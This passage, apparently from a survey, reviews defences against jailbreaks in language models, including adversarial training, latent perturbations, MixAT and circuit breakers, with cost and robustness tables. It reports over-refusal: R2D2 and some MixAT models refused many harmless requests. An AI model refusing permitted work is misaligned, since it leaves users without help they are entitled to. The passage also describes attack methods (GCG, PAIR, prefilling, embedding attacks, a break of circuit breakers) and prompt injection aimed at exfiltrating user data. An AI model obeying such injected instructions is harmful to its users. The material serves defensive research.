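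The model was also less useful, judging by MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability scored out of 10. It scored 6.0, compared with the 6.5 that Mazeika and colleagues report for Mistral's own chat version of the same base model. A later study of circuit breakers reports 7.6 for that chat version, which widens the gap from 0.5 to 1.6 points. Neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the two models were also trained on different conversations.

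Xhonneux and colleagues found a more serious problem that MT-Bench did not detect. The R2D2 model had partly learned to recognise a style of writing instead of harmful content. It often refused harmless requests, even one to tell a story, if they were phrased as commands, like most of the harmful requests in its training data. When the same requests, harmless or harmful, were phrased more politely, it tended to answer them.

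### Perturbing the embeddings

The first layer of a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Embeddings can change by any amount, so PGD works on them. Xhonneux and colleagues add a perturbation δ<sub>i</sub> to the embedding of each token in a harmful request and limit its length to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length. PGD looks for the perturbations that make a harmful answer *h* most likely. Their continuous adversarial training (CAT) then minimises

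$$
-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x').
$$

Here *x* + δ is the perturbed request, *r* is a refusal, and *x′* and *y* are an ordinary request and its answer. The first term rewards refusing, the second penalises the harmful answer, and the third keeps the model useful. A variant called CAPO replaces the third term with a comparison to the original model's probabilities, so it doesn't need ordinary requests and answers.

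With ten PGD steps, each batch takes 11T of computation under the (M + 1)T rule. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2's full training needs 299 times as many passes as CAPO's. This assumes 2,000 updates for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would reduce the ratio to about 75. The number of passes is also a poor measure of computing time here, because nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward passes, while half of CAPO's are backward passes, which take about twice as much computation as forward passes.

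Xhonneux and colleagues found that much of the robustness to embedding attacks carried over to attacks that use typed prompts, even though most perturbed embeddings match no real text. CAT made all five models they tested more robust on average to GCG, PAIR and another text attack, though PAIR still often succeeded against two of them. Fine-tuning Google's small Gemma model with CAPO but without the embedding attack did not make it more robust. The team also reports a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, although, judging by the *p*-value, this seems to rest on only four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) likewise attributes the approach's efficiency to using PGD instead of a compute-intensive search for prompts.

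CAPO produced about as much robustness with one attack step as with ten, though the balance between robustness and usefulness was slightly worse. If that holds more widely, single-step training would reduce the computation from 11T to 2T. Single-step training for images looked equally promising until researchers discovered catastrophic overfitting, so the CAPO result needs testing with strong attacks.

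### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's later layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) expected this to work better because later layers represent more abstract features than individual words. They used PGD to perturb four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own limit, and changed only the prompt positions. As in CAT, the attack aims for a particular harmful answer.

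On Llama 2 7B, the method used more than 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. It matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of robustness and usefulness.

The results for Llama 3 8B show how much of the gain came from the attack. "Refusal training" uses the same kind of harmful requests and refusals without perturbations, and the last method adds perturbations to both the embeddings and the hidden layers. Prefilling is an attack in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. All figures except the relative passes are in per cent:

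| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Accuracy on MMLU | Relative passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 63.8 | – |
| Refusal training | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 63.9 | 1 |
| With perturbations | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 61.3 | 9 |

Refusal training alone stopped most of the GCG and prefilling attacks that had succeeded before, whereas fine-tuning Gemma without attacks did not. Adding the perturbations took nine times as many passes and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.6 points, but the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the true success rates may be lower.

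### Mixed training and a common test

*MixAT* (2025) combines text attacks with embedding attacks. In about half of the training batches, it replaces each harmful request with a persuasive rewording from another language model, then runs PGD on the rewording's embeddings. PGD therefore searches around a starting point where real attacks are more likely to occur. The rewordings cost less than a dollar per training run.

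The paper also compares several forms of adversarial training on Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. It counts a harmful request as broken if any of seven tests succeeds, including simply making the request unchanged. Its measure of over-refusal is XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests, some of which superficially resemble harmful ones. The attack and XSTest figures are in per cent:

| Method | GPU-hours | Estimated cost | GCG | PAIR | Any test | Harmless requests answered |
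|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | – | – | 85.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 128 (A100) | $192 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 13.3 (A100) | $20 | 12.5 | 55.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Latent, close to original model | 1.7 (H200) | $8 | 45.0 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| Latent, with ordinary conversations | 1.7 (H200) | $8 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 38.4 |
| Rewordings only | 5.7 (A100) | $9 | 55.0 | 15.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
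| MixAT | 8.0 (A100) | $11 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 16.0 (H200) | $80 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

The H200 is a newer and faster GPU than the A100. The paper gives a single training compute figure for latent adversarial training, which the table repeats for both versions. R2D2 took about ten times as many GPU-hours as CAT, a much smaller ratio than those based on the number of passes.

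R2D2 blocked every GCG attack, but at least one of the attacks tested succeeded on 77.5% of the harmful requests. For MixAT, the figure was 15.0%, and the model answered more than twice as many harmless requests as R2D2. Making a tenth of MixAT's training examples with GCG reduced the figure to 7.5%, a difference of three requests in a test of only 40. Training then took almost eight times as long on the same card, and the model refused more harmless requests.

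MixAT made larger models more robust, but they also refused many more harmless requests. Training the open model Qwen2.5-32B with MixAT cost about $53 and reduced the share of harmful requests open to at least one attack from 100% to 7.5%. However, the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 98.8% to 47.2%. Training the same model with CAT cost $113, left 82.5% of harmful requests open to at least one attack, and resulted in even fewer answers to harmless requests. On Llama 3 8B, MixAT left 25% of harmful requests open to at least one attack, so the paper's headline figure of below 20% does not hold for every model.

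Attacks have to keep up with the model during training. When the researchers made all the adversarial examples in advance against the original model, the success rate across all tests rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. (The paper gives MixAT's result on Zephyr as 12.5% in its text and 15% in its main table.)

Results for the same model also vary greatly between studies. Xhonneux and colleagues measured PAIR's success rate at 40% against R2D2 and 10% against their CAT model. *MixAT* reports 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for the CAT model that Xhonneux's group released, which reverses the ranking. Differences in how researchers run PAIR and the use of only 40 test requests may both contribute.

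### Circuit breakers

A model must compute a harmful answer internally before it can give one, however the attacker words the request. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore train the model to disrupt that computation. Their method is a specialised robust-learning algorithm because it changes the training objective and uses no attack.

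It needs a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary ones. Let *h*₀ be the activations of the original model at a chosen layer and *h* those of the model in training. The loss is

$$
c_s\,\max\big(0,\cos(h,h_0)\big)+c_r\,\lVert h-h_0\rVert_2 ,
$$

with the first term calculated on harmful text and the second on ordinary text. The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If the original activations are (3, 4), unchanged activations have a cosine of 1, while (4, −3) is at a right angle and has a cosine of 0. The first term thus pushes the activations for harmful text away from the pattern that would produce a harmful answer, and the second leaves ordinary text alone. The weight *c<sub>s</sub>* starts high, and *c<sub>r</sub>* rises from zero until the two are equal.

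Each update takes about 1.3T because it needs a forward pass through the original model as well as the usual training pass. Zou and colleagues trained for only 150 updates with 16 examples per batch, on layers 10 and 20. This took 20 minutes on one A100, compared with 128 GPU-hours for R2D2 and 8 for MixAT.

They compared circuit breakers with the R2D2 model. The first five rows below give attack success rates in per cent:

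| Measure | Mistral 7B Instruct | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |
| Harmless requests refused (%) | 2.0 | 10.6 | 3.4 |

R2D2 did better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack used in its training, and against harmful requests in other languages. Circuit breakers did better on the other eight tests, with much less computation and almost no loss on MT-Bench. On Llama 3 8B, they reduced the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

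This comparison of the two strategies is weaker than it looks, partly because the circuit breakers started from Mistral's finished chat model and R2D2 started from the base model, which probably explains part of the gap in usefulness. R2D2 is also a compute-heavy form of adversarial training with unusually high over-refusal. Zou and colleagues did not compare circuit breakers with CAT or latent adversarial training, and the main comparison in *MixAT* leaves out circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues also measured over-refusal on 500 real user requests, whereas *MixAT* used XSTest, which Zou and colleagues had included in their training data.

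Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the embedding attack and reached a 100% success rate against the models with circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues had reported 15.7% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama 3. Adversarial logit pairing failed in a similar way when Engstrom and colleagues ran more attack steps. However, an attacker can alter embeddings only with direct access to the model's weights, and Zou and colleagues had called this threat model unrealistically strong. Schwinn accepts that the finding may not apply to attacks that use ordinary text, but thinks the original claims may have overestimated robustness.

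Zou and colleagues also trained a small classifier to detect harmful content in the activations without changing them, and stopped the answer as soon as it found any. Across five tests on Mistral, attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time with this monitor and 11.2% with circuit breakers. The attacker did not know about the monitor, so an attack designed to avoid it might succeed more often.

### Model size and the attacker's computing budget

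Larger image networks usually gained robustness from adversarial training. Size alone helps language models less reliably. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within six families of chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested a much wider range of model sizes, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They mainly turned the models into classifiers, for example to detect spam or judge whether a film review is positive, because a classifier's mistakes are easy to count. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest model almost every time and the 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which tested chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7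 billion parameters, also found that greater size does not consistently improve robustness, and that giving the attack more computation predictably raises its success rate.

Howe and colleagues then trained their classifiers adversarially. In each round, they attacked 200 examples, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. The pool keeps old adversarial examples, as RAD does for spam filters, but the fixed sample size stops each round from growing. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total, because each round took much longer.

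Computation for both attack and defence is given here as a share of the computation used to train the original model. On spam, an attack using a millionth of that amount per message succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. Adversarial training using a hundred-thousandth of that amount, equal to the computation for attacking ten messages, reduced the success rate to below 10%.

Attackers can still catch up, because at every model size Howe and colleagues tested, doubling the computation for adversarial training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate. If each doubling multiplied the attacker's computation by 1.5, ten doublings would multiply the developer's by 1,024 and the attacker's by 58. But larger models started from a better position, and the researchers think defence could eventually gain the advantage if developers keep increasing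 both model size and adversarial training. They base this extrapolation mostly on classifiers. They also trained on GCG attacks, and acknowledge that perturbing activations takes less computation and might shift the balance towards the developer.

Robustness transferred only partly to new attacks. Models trained against suffixes also resisted a weaker suffix attack. When the attacker put the added text slightly before the end of the prompt, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model reliably resisted text added at the beginning.

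### Prompt injection in deployed models

The attacker in the jailbreak tests is the user, but in an indirect prompt injection it is a third party who hides instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. The attacker might instruct an assistant to send the user's private data to a stranger. These instructions can appear anywhere in a document, so the poor transfer between positions in Howe and colleagues' experiments is a concern for this kind of attack.

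*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested defences for its Gemini models, first with fixed attacks and then with adaptive ones, which take the defence into account. The company also fine-tuned Gemini on adversarial examples to help it deal with injected instructions, evaluated Gemini 2.5 under adaptive attacks, and combined adversarial training with other defences.

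The costs of training open models are only a rough guide to the cost for a deployed system of this kind. *MixAT* found that costs grew roughly in proportion to model size, but it tested only models of up to 32 billion parameters, and only against jailbreaks. Training against injections also requires examples of documents, tools and tasks, which may be much longer than a single harmful request and so take more computation per pass.

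Circuit breakers suit prompt injection less well. Zou and colleagues designed them for content that a model should never produce, whereas an injected instruction may ask for something harmless, such as forwarding an email. They also tested a model that can call software functions, forcing it to begin its answer with a function call. Circuit breakers reduced compliance from 82% to 14%, but the users' requests in that test were harmful. With an injection, the same action can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it, and adversarial training can include examples of both.
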